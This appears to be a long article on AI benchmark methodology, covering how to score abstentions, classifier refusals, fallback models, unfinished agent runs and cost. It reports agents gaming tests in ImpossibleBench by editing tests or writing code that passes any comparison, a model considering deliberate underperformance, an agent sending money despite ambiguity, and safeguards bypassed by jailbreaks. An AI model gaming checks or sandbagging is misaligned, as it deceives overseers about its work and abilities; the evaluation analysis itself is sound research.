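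The fairest comparison in the study is at matched coverage. The researchers took answers the model gave without the payoffs and principles, ranked them by its stated confidence, and kept as many as I-CALM had given. On GPT-5 mini this method did slightly better than I-CALM, with a 32.3% error rate and a J of 0.482. I-CALM did better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and much better on Llama. The reported 28.7% improvement in J appears to be the average of an 8% loss, a 16% gain and a 78% gain, so it comes mainly from Llama, the weakest of the three models.

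Another of their tests complicates the argument about incentives. Raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini far more cautious, but the error rate among its answers barely moved (41.8% before, 42.5% after). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%. Models evidently don't work out the expected score of each answer from the prompt. This suggests that announcing a new scoring rule at test time may not produce the behaviour the arithmetic predicts. It doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with the behaviour that training rewards.

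The 36% also depends on the wording of the second prompt, since a different one might draw out better or worse guesses.

### High accuracy from a model that seldom answers

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering".

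ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy among attempted questions, 54.0%, while the other seven models ranged from 26.1% to 37.9%. These figures cover both versions of the questions, with and without the right answer among the options, so a model that never abstained couldn't score above 50%. But when the right answer was among the options, Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, and the published rates imply that it picked the right answer about 34% of the time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which almost never abstained, picked it more than 57% of the time.

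Astra's caution did have a benefit, since it chose a wrong option on only about 3% of the same questions, compared with roughly 42% for Sol. A researcher who would act on a wrong answer might well prefer Astra. Still, if Astra could have answered at least as many of these Arctic questions correctly as Sol did, it would have been right on more than a third of the ones it skipped.

Wilcox and colleagues also report an overall score that credits a correct answer when one is available and an abstention when none is. Always abstaining would earn 50%. Astra scored 54.1%, and the other seven models scored below 50%. No expert checked the questions, and some options marked wrong may be defensible.

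How often a model abstains also depends on how the test allows it to. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave models several questions about one passage with a shared list of options, after deleting the right answers to some of them. The instructions allowed "none" as a reply. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were about equally accurate on the questions that still had a right answer (75.0% and 75.3%), but they answered 27.8% and 69.8% of those whose right answer had been deleted. With ordinary multiple choice and "none of these" printed as an option, those rates fell to 12.0% and 24.2%, and the gap between the two models shrank from 42 points to 12. However, ten of the eleven models tested this way also declined more of the questions that still had a right answer.

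The research group Epoch AI has dealt with this on one benchmark, SimpleQA Verified, by discouraging abstention. The benchmark is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and Epoch AI reports accuracy over all of them. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, when models were given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, so their accuracies reflected willingness to answer as well as knowledge. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and retired the old scores. Among the retested models, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores measure knowledge better, but they don't measure how well a model recognizes when it should decline to answer.

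## Refused benchmark questions and model rankings

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters stopped many ordinary benchmark questions from reaching the model. Telling a model to guess, as Epoch AI now does on SimpleQA Verified, doesn't help with questions it never receives. Evaluators had to decide how to score the blocked questions, and on one science test that choice alone moved the model from second place to 94th.

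Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request that a classifier flagged. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5, as most evaluators did, got refusals to flagged requests unless they had switched on this fallback.

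At launch, Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. They were especially broad in biology. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small study, tested both models on 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

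### Three rules for a blocked question

An evaluator can drop the blocked questions, count the fallback model's answers, or score each refusal as zero. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected evaluators' results under these rules.

The biggest change was on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when it counted Opus 4.8's answers, which put Fable 5 second, and at 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures.

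If both figures come from the same run, they give a range for the answered-only score. Opus 4.8's answers contributed 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.62% of the questions. They blocked at most 44.44%, because Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore between about 89% (55.56/62.38) and 100%.

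Anthropic's system card gives a fourth figure, 94.1% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights.

| Score on GPQA Diamond | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions only | 89–100% | How accurate Fable 5's own answers are |
| Fallback answers included | 93.2% | What a customer gets with the fallback on |
| Refusals as zero | 55.6% | What Fable 5 gets right without another model's help |
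| Mythos 5 | 94.1% | What the underlying model can do |

The third row also shows the performance a customer gets when they use Fable 5 through their own software without switching on the fallback. The underlying model scored about 39 points higher, so this row is a poor measure of its ability.

The choice of rule hardly affected Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI says in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA, and that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 5 points on the index. Fable 5 therefore beat Opus 4.8 under either rule, but the overall score doesn't show that the model refused over a third of the questions on a science test.

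Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 64.9 that included fallback answers from Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallbacks on 9% of questions.

Fable 5 would probably still have led Humanity's Last Exam if refusals had been scored as zero. Opus 4.8 answered the 9% of questions that Fable 5 refused. If it got about 46% of them right, as it did on the whole test, its answers added about 4 points (0.09 × 46), and Fable 5 would have scored about 49% without them. Fable 5 would have fallen behind Opus 4.8 only if Opus 4.8 had got more than about 78% of those questions right (7/9).

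### Comparing other models on the same tasks

A model's score on the questions it answered is easier to interpret if the evaluator also scores the other models on those questions. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long professional tasks, built with more than 250 industry experts. The Batch reports results for Fable 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which could switch to Opus 4.8 partway through a task.

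| Pass rate | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Fable 5 did entirely by itself | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| All tasks, with fallback | 22.0% | 24.0% | not given |

The Batch says that Fable 5 ranks highest on questions it answered without a fallback, but here it was a point behind GPT-5.5.

When Opus 4.8 took over some or all of a task, the pass rate was 17.6%. GPT-5.5's two scores are so close that it must have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. That suggests the tasks weren't unusually hard, and that Fable 5's pass rate fell because a weaker model took over.

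The figures are not fully consistent. The Batch says Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would make the combined pass rate 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over on only about 15% of tasks.

### When every question is blocked

ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled form, without seeing the source code. Fable 5's classifiers treated this as a cybersecurity task. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that the model refused every task but still topped the leaderboard.

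A model that refuses every question scores 0% if refusals count as zero, and its answered-only score is undefined. If the leaderboard did rank Fable 5 first, it must have counted fallback answers, all of which came from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic didn't publish a ProgramBench score for Fable 5, explaining that its classifiers block this kind of task. On 166 of the tasks, Mythos 5 scored 84–93% and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%, depending on how many working sessions they had. So even a score that counted the fallback model's answers, from Opus 4.8, would understate what the underlying model, Mythos 5, can do.

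### Why the answered-only score is not the model's ability

The answered-only score includes no zeros for refusals and no answers from a weaker model. It is a reasonable estimate of the underlying model's ability if the blocked questions are about as hard for the model as the others. But Fable 5's classifiers blocked questions by subject, so the blocked questions may have been harder or easier for the model than the rest.

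The MMLU test had 15 questions in each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The four subjects with blocked questions made up half of the full test but only 17 of the 77 answered questions, or 22%.

Suppose a model gets 95% of the questions right in those four subjects and 85% in the other four. Its accuracy on the whole test is 90%, but its answered-only score is

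(17 × 0.95 + 60 × 0.85) / 77 = 87.2%

If the model is instead better at the other four subjects, with the two percentages swapped, its answered-only score is 92.8%. Its true average is 90% in both cases.

An evaluator could calculate accuracy within each subject and then give every subject its original weight. But high-school biology has no answers to score, and even in chemistry, the six answered questions may differ from the nine unanswered ones.

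Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command-line environment, suggest how much this can matter. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. Assume that Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 on all the other attempts, and that Opus 4.8 did as well after taking over as it would have done from the start. Then

loss on the attempts with a fallback: (88.0 − 84.3) / 0.209 = 17.7 points

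lead over Opus 4.8 on the other attempts: (84.3 − 82.7) / 0.791 = 2.0 points

Under these assumptions, an evaluator who compared the models only on attempts without a fallback would find a lead of 2 points, whereas the underlying model led Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points over the whole test. Each model made 445 attempts, so chance could explain much of the 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Still, classifiers designed to block a model's most dangerous skills would be expected to trigger often where the model was furthest ahead.

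Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out a whole subject. *VeriHarness* (2026) uses the code, office and web tasks from the WorkBuddy Bench benchmark but skips its security tasks because they consistently set off safety alerts. Every model gets the same tasks, which keeps the comparison fair, but the results don't cover security work.

### Scores that change with the safeguards

Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and then rereleased it with a new cybersecurity classifier. The company Mercor reran its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, and published the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. With fallbacks to Opus 4.8, Fable 5's score dropped by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, but it still ranked first.

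Nearly all of the loss was in tasks about diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On tasks about connecting software systems, it fell only from 61.3% to 59.3%. Fable 5 also solved nearly as many tasks as before on Mercor's separate test of professional work (243 of 480, down from 246). Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier, which flagged more harmless debugging requests.

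In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could start using it sooner. In Anthropic's tests across its products, the update cut biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Claude Opus 5.

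The June score of 55.56% on GPQA is therefore probably out of date. The score may have risen less than expected from the 85% figure, which reflects the questions customers ask, including many about symptoms and lab results. Graduate-level science questions may trigger the classifiers more often than those do.

Scores that include fallback answers can also rise when the fallback model improves, even if the main model stays the same. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 at 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, up from 53% in June. Fewer blocked questions, a stronger fallback model, or a change in how the test was run could explain the rise.

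For Fable 5.1, released in September, Artificial Analysis again counted fallback answers and gave the model 66 on its index. Fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 8% from June, which was a share of tasks.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with fallback answers and scores that count every task with a fallback as a failure. On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a fallback, and the score was 22.90% by the first rule and 10.69% by the second. These percentages correspond to 60 and 28 successes:

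| SRE Bench tasks | Successes | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 28 | 67 | 41.8% |
| With help from a fallback model | 32 | 195 | 16.4% |
| All, with fallback | 60 | 262 | 22.9% |
| All, with fallback tasks as failures | 28 | 262 | 10.7% |

The answered-only score is almost four times the score when fallback tasks count as failures. The gap between 41.8% and 16.4% could arise because the fallback models are weaker, because the blocked tasks are harder, or because switching models disrupts the work. Running a fallback model alone on the same sets of 67 and 195 tasks would help separate these explanations.

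Vals AI's rule may be too harsh on long tasks. Fable 5.1 might do nearly all the work and need a fallback for one step, but the whole task would still count as a failure.

Evaluators who don't choose a rule for scoring refusals may end up with zeros by default. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. According to *Fallbacks*, part of its documentation, a refused task is normally scored zero, which looks just like a real failure. Evaluators can instead make the software report an error when a model refuses, or switch on a fallback to another model and record which model produced each response.

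When the fallback is on and another model answers, Anthropic's system doesn't report which category of request triggered the block. To find out whether blocks cluster by subject, evaluators need to run the benchmark with the fallback off or label the questions by subject themselves. The problem is no longer limited to Fable, since Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists similar classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

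### Refusals in tests of dangerous capability

Some evaluations test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Refusing is then the right behaviour, but evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model would have been able to help.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how much ability refusals can hide. With the fallback off, Fable 5's classifiers kept it from making any progress on tests of offensive skills. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, was the most capable model at cyber tasks that Anthropic had evaluated. Fable 5's result is good evidence that the classifiers are effective against people who don't try to bypass them, but it would be dangerous to conclude that the model can't hack.

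Developers need to know what the model can do because safeguards can fail. A user might find a jailbreak, or a thief might copy the weights and run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic discusses the risk of theft in the system card, which says that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological capabilities. The developer also needs to know how dangerous those capabilities are to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

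A model may still refuse questions with its classifiers switched off, because it may also have learned to refuse during training. Evaluators therefore use a *helpful-only* version, which lacks the training or other safeguards that make a model decline harmful requests. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 when experts probed the model for help with chemical and biological weapons, in trials of how much it helped people plan such attacks, and in automated tests on known biological weapons. Outside evaluators may get a version without refusal training, a version with it, or both.

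Even a few refusals could change the conclusion of such a test. On one long virology task, the model scored 0.91, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Suppose that score was the average of eight equally good attempts. If the model had refused one and scored zero on it, the average would have been 0.91 × 7/8, or just under 0.80, and no longer notable.

Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for tests that it judged unlikely to cause refusals. In one of these, the model had to predict and design RNA sequences from numerical data without knowing what the numbers measured.

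Helpful-only versions also have weaknesses. Anthropic used one from an earlier version of Mythos 5 and didn't directly compare its performance with the final model's, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be similar. The helpful-only version also considered refusing, or doing worse than it could, on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, but Anthropic doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions.

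A model that deliberately does worse than it can is harder to detect than one that refuses, because it still produces an answer to grade. A model can also score low without underperforming on purpose. On a second virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.81 of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic read the responses and attributed the drop to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. It didn't treat the drop as evidence of lower capability.

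## Agent runs that stop before the task is done

Unlike a blocked exam question, an agent run that stops halfway may leave something to grade, because the agent may already have read files, sent messages or spent money. Evaluators have to decide whether to keep such a run and how to score the completed part.

### Why runs end early

Dropping unfinished runs is safe only if the reason they ended has nothing to do with the agent or the difficulty of the task.

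| Why the run ended | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent quit or asked for help | It finds two payees called "Rent" and asks which one to pay | The model's caution and its instructions |
| The agent refused midway | It reads the files, then declines to write the threatening letter | The model's safety training |
| The agent ran out of steps, time or context (the text a model can hold at once) | It rereads the same log until it hits the limit | The model's efficiency, the size of the limit and the speed of the server |
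| The agent caused a crash | It fills the disk with temporary files | The agent's own actions |
| Something else caused a crash | The data centre loses power | Mostly chance |

Only the power cut is plausibly accidental, and even accidents interrupt long runs more often than short ones. If a server has a 1% chance of failing in any minute, a ten-minute run has about a 90% chance of avoiding a failure, and an hour-long run has about a 55% chance. Rerunning the lost runs is safer than dropping them, because dropping them would mostly remove long tasks and would remove more runs from a slow agent than from a fast one.

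Some models hit a step limit far more often than others, even when the limit is the same for all of them. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 146 problems in analysing data on where genes are active within a tissue, with a limit of 100 steps per run. All 119 runs that hit the limit came from Grok-4 or Grok-4.1, and all of them failed. These two models made about seven formatting errors per run and used up steps correcting them. The researchers checked by hand and blamed the models, not the test software.

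Limits also remove some tasks more often than others. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied 120 runs by three software-repair agents. For two of the agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, which they attributed to task complexity. An evaluator who drops runs that hit a limit is therefore likely to drop hard tasks. In SpatialBench, however, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 26% of its one-step runs and 50% of its runs with six or more steps, so a very tight limit could stop some runs that would have passed.

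### Failure, partial credit or exclusion

Workman and colleagues count a run as a failure if it crashes, reaches the step limit or is missing from the records. They call this conservative because it penalises models that crash. But if the server caused the crash, the rule also gives that model's rivals an undeserved advantage. The rule is easier to defend for runs that hit the limit, because the agent did not solve the problem within the 100 steps allowed.

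Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, give zero to any session that runs out of time or messages and exclude sessions that crash. This works well if the crashes are accidental.

AgentHarm gives partial credit, which distinguishes an agent that nearly finished a task from one that never started. However, some tasks, such as booking a train, are of little use to the user unless they are finished.

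Dropping timeouts can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A times out on 10 and passes 63, while agent B times out on 40 and passes 48. If timeouts count as failures, A leads by 63% to 48%. If the evaluator drops them, B leads by 80% (48 out of 60) to 70% (63 out of 90). B's developer could raise that score further by making the agent stall on difficult tasks.

SpatialBench contains a real example. Besides the overall results, Workman and colleagues publish pass rates by number of steps, and that breakdown leaves out some runs. Multiplying the pass rates by the numbers of runs gives the following totals:

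| Model | Passed | All runs | Pass rate | Runs in the breakdown | Pass rate in the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 120 | 438 | 27.4% | 425 | 28.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 108 | 438 | 24.7% | 336 | 32.1% |

The breakdown includes every run that either model passed, so the 13 GPT-5.1 runs and 102 Grok-4.1 runs missing from it were all failures. Presumably they crashed, hit the limit or produced no usable answer. GPT-5.1 leads by almost three points over all runs, but Grok-4.1 leads by almost four in the breakdown. The benchmark's headline scores use all the runs, so they don't have this problem.

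When agents have a tight action limit, dropping the runs that reach it can remove nearly all the failures. In *DetourBench* (2026), five models attempted 25 tasks three times each, and each run could use at most 1.5 times the smallest number of actions needed to solve the task. Of the 375 runs, 99 failed, 95 of them because they reached this limit. Without those 95, the success rate would be 276 out of 280, or 98.6%. The models' actual success rates ranged from 58.7% to 96.0%.

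### When the agent may quit

Stopping is sometimes the best thing an agent can do, but it creates the same scoring problem as abstaining on a quiz. An agent that stops whenever it is unsure completes fewer and probably easier runs, so a safety score based only on completed runs could improve even if the agent is no more careful in the runs it finishes. But counting every stop as a failure rewards the agent for continuing even when it should stop.

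*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested how an option to quit affected 12 models. It used ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. The 144 scenarios involve harmless requests that leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note lists two addresses.

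Each model worked under three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention quitting. The "simple quit" prompt allowed the agent to stop at any time. The "specified quit" prompt required it to stop if, for example, it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible next actions. In the Bitcoin case, the agent with the simple quit prompt noticed the two addresses and sent the money to the first one anyway. With the specified quit prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

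Another model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, while the simple prompt raised safety by only 0.17. These are some of the results for the specified prompt:

| Model | Quit rate | Safety: baseline → specified quit | Helpfulness: baseline → specified quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
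| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

Claude quit in 104 scenarios and continued in 40. Its exact safety score of 2.223 can't be an average of whole-number grades over only 40 runs, so the score must include runs in which it quit. Risky behaviour therefore fell across the test as a whole, and the safety gain doesn't come from excluding the runs Claude quit.

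It is unclear whether Claude also behaved better when it carried on. If all its quits earned the full 3 points, its other runs averaged only about 0.2, far below the baseline average of 1.01. If its other runs matched the baseline average, the quits averaged about 2.7, and quitting accounts for the entire gain. Bonagiri and colleagues could find out by comparing the 40 runs in which Claude carried on with the baseline runs on the same scenarios.

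The average loss of helpfulness was small (−0.03) partly because it includes six open-weight models, most of which seldom quit and became slightly more helpful. For the six proprietary models, the loss was about 0.10. Helpfulness was also low to begin with, since a score of 1 means only a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted. In addition, the grading instructions favour an agent that explains clearly what it still needs to know. Most importantly, every ToolEmu scenario is risky by design, so the study gives little idea of how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon an ordinary request it could have handled safely.

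### Flagging an impossible task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied quitting on tasks that no agent can complete honestly. The researchers changed the tests for programming problems to contradict the instructions. In the "conflicting" version, the tests might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. An agent can pass only by cheating, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. GPT-5 once wrote code that tested as equal to any text it was compared with.

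On the conflicting version of 349 software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%. The prompt already included an instruction to stop if they found a flawed test, but the set-up kept returning failed submissions for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let the agents submit a phrase that called for human help and immediately ended the run. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

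These rates cover all tasks, including flagged ones, so cheating became rarer overall. The rate among unflagged tasks could have moved in either direction. If GPT-5 flagged 50 of every 100 tasks, it cheated on 9 of the other 50, or 18%. If it flagged 85, it cheated on 9 of the other 15, or 60%, which is higher than before. In the second case, an evaluator who dropped flagged runs might conclude that the option had made GPT-5 less honest, even though it had prevented five-sixths of the cheating.

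A shorter run also gives an agent fewer chances to cheat, but this probably explains little of the improvement. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across all the models only from 33% to 38%.

Every altered task is impossible, so flagging is always correct here. Zhong and colleagues report that the option to flag lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks by a relatively small amount. The ToolEmu study lacks this comparison. An evaluator needs both impossible and solvable tasks, just as a test of refusals needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

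### What an unfinished run still shows

Suppose an agent has to reorganise a company's shared drive. It deletes the old folders, starts copying the new ones and runs out of time. The evaluator doesn't know whether it would have finished, but the deletions have happened and belong in the harm score. Leaving out the run would discard observed damage, and scoring its harm as zero would be false. (The same is true of agents that do harm and then refuse.)

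ToolEmu's safety grader handles unfinished runs well because it checks every action the agent carried out. An agent that sends Bitcoin to the wrong address and then quits still gets a low safety score. ImpossibleBench is less thorough because it counts only passing submissions as cheating. If an agent edits the tests, still fails and then asks for help, the attempt doesn't count toward the cheating rate.

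The harm recorded before an agent stops is usually less than a longer run would have caused. Occasionally it is more, for example if the agent was about to restore files it had deleted. If an agent usually stops after two steps, a low harm total is weak evidence that it is safe, unless it will stop just as early when people use it.

Unfinished runs also contain information about ability. In DetourBench, a program can search every possible route through a task, so it can work out how many more actions an interrupted agent needed. Progress is

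progress = 1 − (actions still needed / smallest number of actions for the whole task)

An agent that stops three actions short on a 12-action task scores 1 − 3/12, or 0.75. The runs that used up their budget ended a median of three actions from the goal, and 47 of them ended within two actions of it. Many of these runs might have succeeded with a slightly larger budget, but the researchers didn't test other budgets.

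Sometimes an agent makes a wrong decision that it can't reverse and that makes the task impossible to solve. *DetourBench* counts these runs separately instead of making up a number of remaining actions for them, much as Rubin put an asterisk in place of a dead patient's quality of life. The method depends on small, artificial tasks with a known shortest route. For most real jobs, nobody can calculate how much work was left, so evaluators have to settle for a checklist of completed steps.

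### When timeouts fall and scores rise

Hwang and colleagues trained teams of agents to improve themselves by revising their instructions, notes and membership. One test used LoCoBench, which sets tasks on large codebases, with a limit of 900 seconds per session. The table shows some results for teams that used only the stronger of two models. The last column is the success rate divided by the share of sessions that didn't time out.

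| Team | Sessions timed out | Success, all sessions | Success, without timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2% | 63.0% | 82.0% |
| SkillOpt, no rules for working together | 12.8% | 76.8% | 88.1% |
| SkillOpt, group review | 5.1% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| SkillOpt, leader decides | 4.4% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| MemRL, leader decides | 11.8% | 56.2% | 63.7% |

SkillOpt rewrites each agent's page of advice based on its past runs, and MemRL stores summaries of past attempts for the agent to consult. Excluding runs that timed out would put the SkillOpt team with no rules slightly ahead of the SkillOpt team with group review, even though the team with no rules solved a smaller share of all tasks, by six percentage points.

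The best team's score rose 24.2 points, from 63.0% to 87.2%. If its timeouts had fallen to 4.4% while its success rate in the other sessions stayed at 82.0%, it would have scored 0.956 × 82.0, or 78.4%. So about 15 of the 24 points came from finishing on time, and about 9 from succeeding more often in the sessions it finished. This split is approximate, because the tasks that used to time out may be harder than the rest.

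The team finished on time mainly by leaving the work to one agent. It adopted a rule that its planner should write the code and removed the developer role. The average number of active agents fell from 3.2 to 1, and calls to the model fell from 73 per session to 18. Much of the gain may therefore come from less waiting rather than better programming. Hwang and colleagues point out that up to six sessions shared the same processors, so teams with many active agents may have slowed themselves down. Rerunning the untrained team with a longer time limit, or with its own processors, would show how much of the improvement remains.

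Still, finishing on time is an advantage if users face similar limits. Before any training, a team that mixed strong and weak models scored 80.5%, compared with 73.1% for one strong model working alone. Most of that lead came from fewer timeouts, which fell from 12.8% to 5.4% because the weak models took over much of the reading. Excluding timed-out runs raises the scores to 85.1% and 83.8%, which hides the main benefit of having a team.

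Fewer timeouts don't always mean a better agent, however. The MemRL team in the table timed out about half as often as the untrained team, but its score fell by nearly 7 points because it failed more of the tasks it finished. Each training method ran only once under each set of rules, so another MemRL run might turn out differently.

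## Time and cost measured only on successful attempts

Evaluators often report an agent's speed or cost as an average over only its successful runs, partly because a failed run has no finishing time. But an agent that can only do easy tasks succeeds only in short, inexpensive runs, so this average makes it look fast and cheap.

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard.

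| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Cost of each easy attempt | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Hard tasks solved | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Cost of each hard attempt | $6.00 | $8.00 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $3.22 | $1.20 |
| Total spending | $350 | $460 |
| Total spending / successes | $3.89 | $9.20 |

Agent B costs more than agent A on every task, but its successful runs cost less than half as much on average as A's. Agent A's average is higher because it includes 40 hard tasks that B couldn't do. The same thing can happen with minutes instead of dollars.

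### Cost per success

The last row of the table is the *cost per success*:

cost per success = total spending / number of successes

Total cost per success includes the money spent on failures, which here is enough to put A ahead. But it doesn't adjust for difficulty. Suppose agent C solves the same easy tasks as B at the same price, but gives up on each hard task after spending ten cents. C spends $65 on 50 successes, or $1.30 each, which makes A look three times as expensive. A solves 40 more tasks than C for an extra $285, or about $7.13 per extra task. A is the better choice for a customer who would pay more than that for a hard task.

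METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has published costs for successful runs only. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert, paid $143.61 an hour, would cost for the same task. If failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, the cost per success is the cost of a run divided by the success rate. When a run costs 10% of the expert's pay, each success therefore costs 20% of that pay for an agent that succeeds half the time, and 100% for one that succeeds one time in ten. So agents were still cheap for tasks they usually solved, but not necessarily for tasks they rarely solved.

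Finding out which runs succeeded also takes time. METR tried agents on six small tasks from its own software, and the software's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to check each attempt. If half the attempts are good, checking takes seven minutes per good attempt. By comparison, three of the six tasks took a maintainer only five minutes to do, although easy tasks were also quicker to check.

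### Wasted steps in failed runs

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, looked at wasted steps instead of money. They gave nine agents questions that required tools, such as working out a bill from photos of a table and a menu. An AI judge then decided which tool results the agent had needed for its answer:

efficiency = tool results needed / all tool results collected

An agent that made five tool calls and needed four of them scores 80%. The main results cover only runs with a correct answer, but an appendix also gives efficiency in failed runs, because the researchers were concerned about survivorship bias. These are some of the averages over four judges:

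| Agent | Accuracy | Efficiency, successful runs | Efficiency, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.7% | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 93.3% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 56.2% | 45.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.5% | none | 95.2% |

Every agent that solved at least one task was less efficient on failed attempts than on successful ones. Claude and GPT-4.1 look equally efficient on successful attempts, but GPT-4.1 wasted more steps on failed ones.

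Kim and colleagues infer that unnecessary tool calls make a correct answer less likely. That may be true, but hard questions could also cause both the extra calls and the wrong answers. They also counted any run of more than ten turns as a failure, which links long runs to failure by definition. Running the same agent several times on the same question would help separate these explanations.

Mistral 7B shows why efficiency in failed runs isn't a good score either. It solved nothing, yet it had the highest efficiency of all nine agents in failed runs, apparently because it stopped as soon as it decided that it couldn't continue. (Its accuracy is above zero because some answers earned credit for resembling the correct text.)

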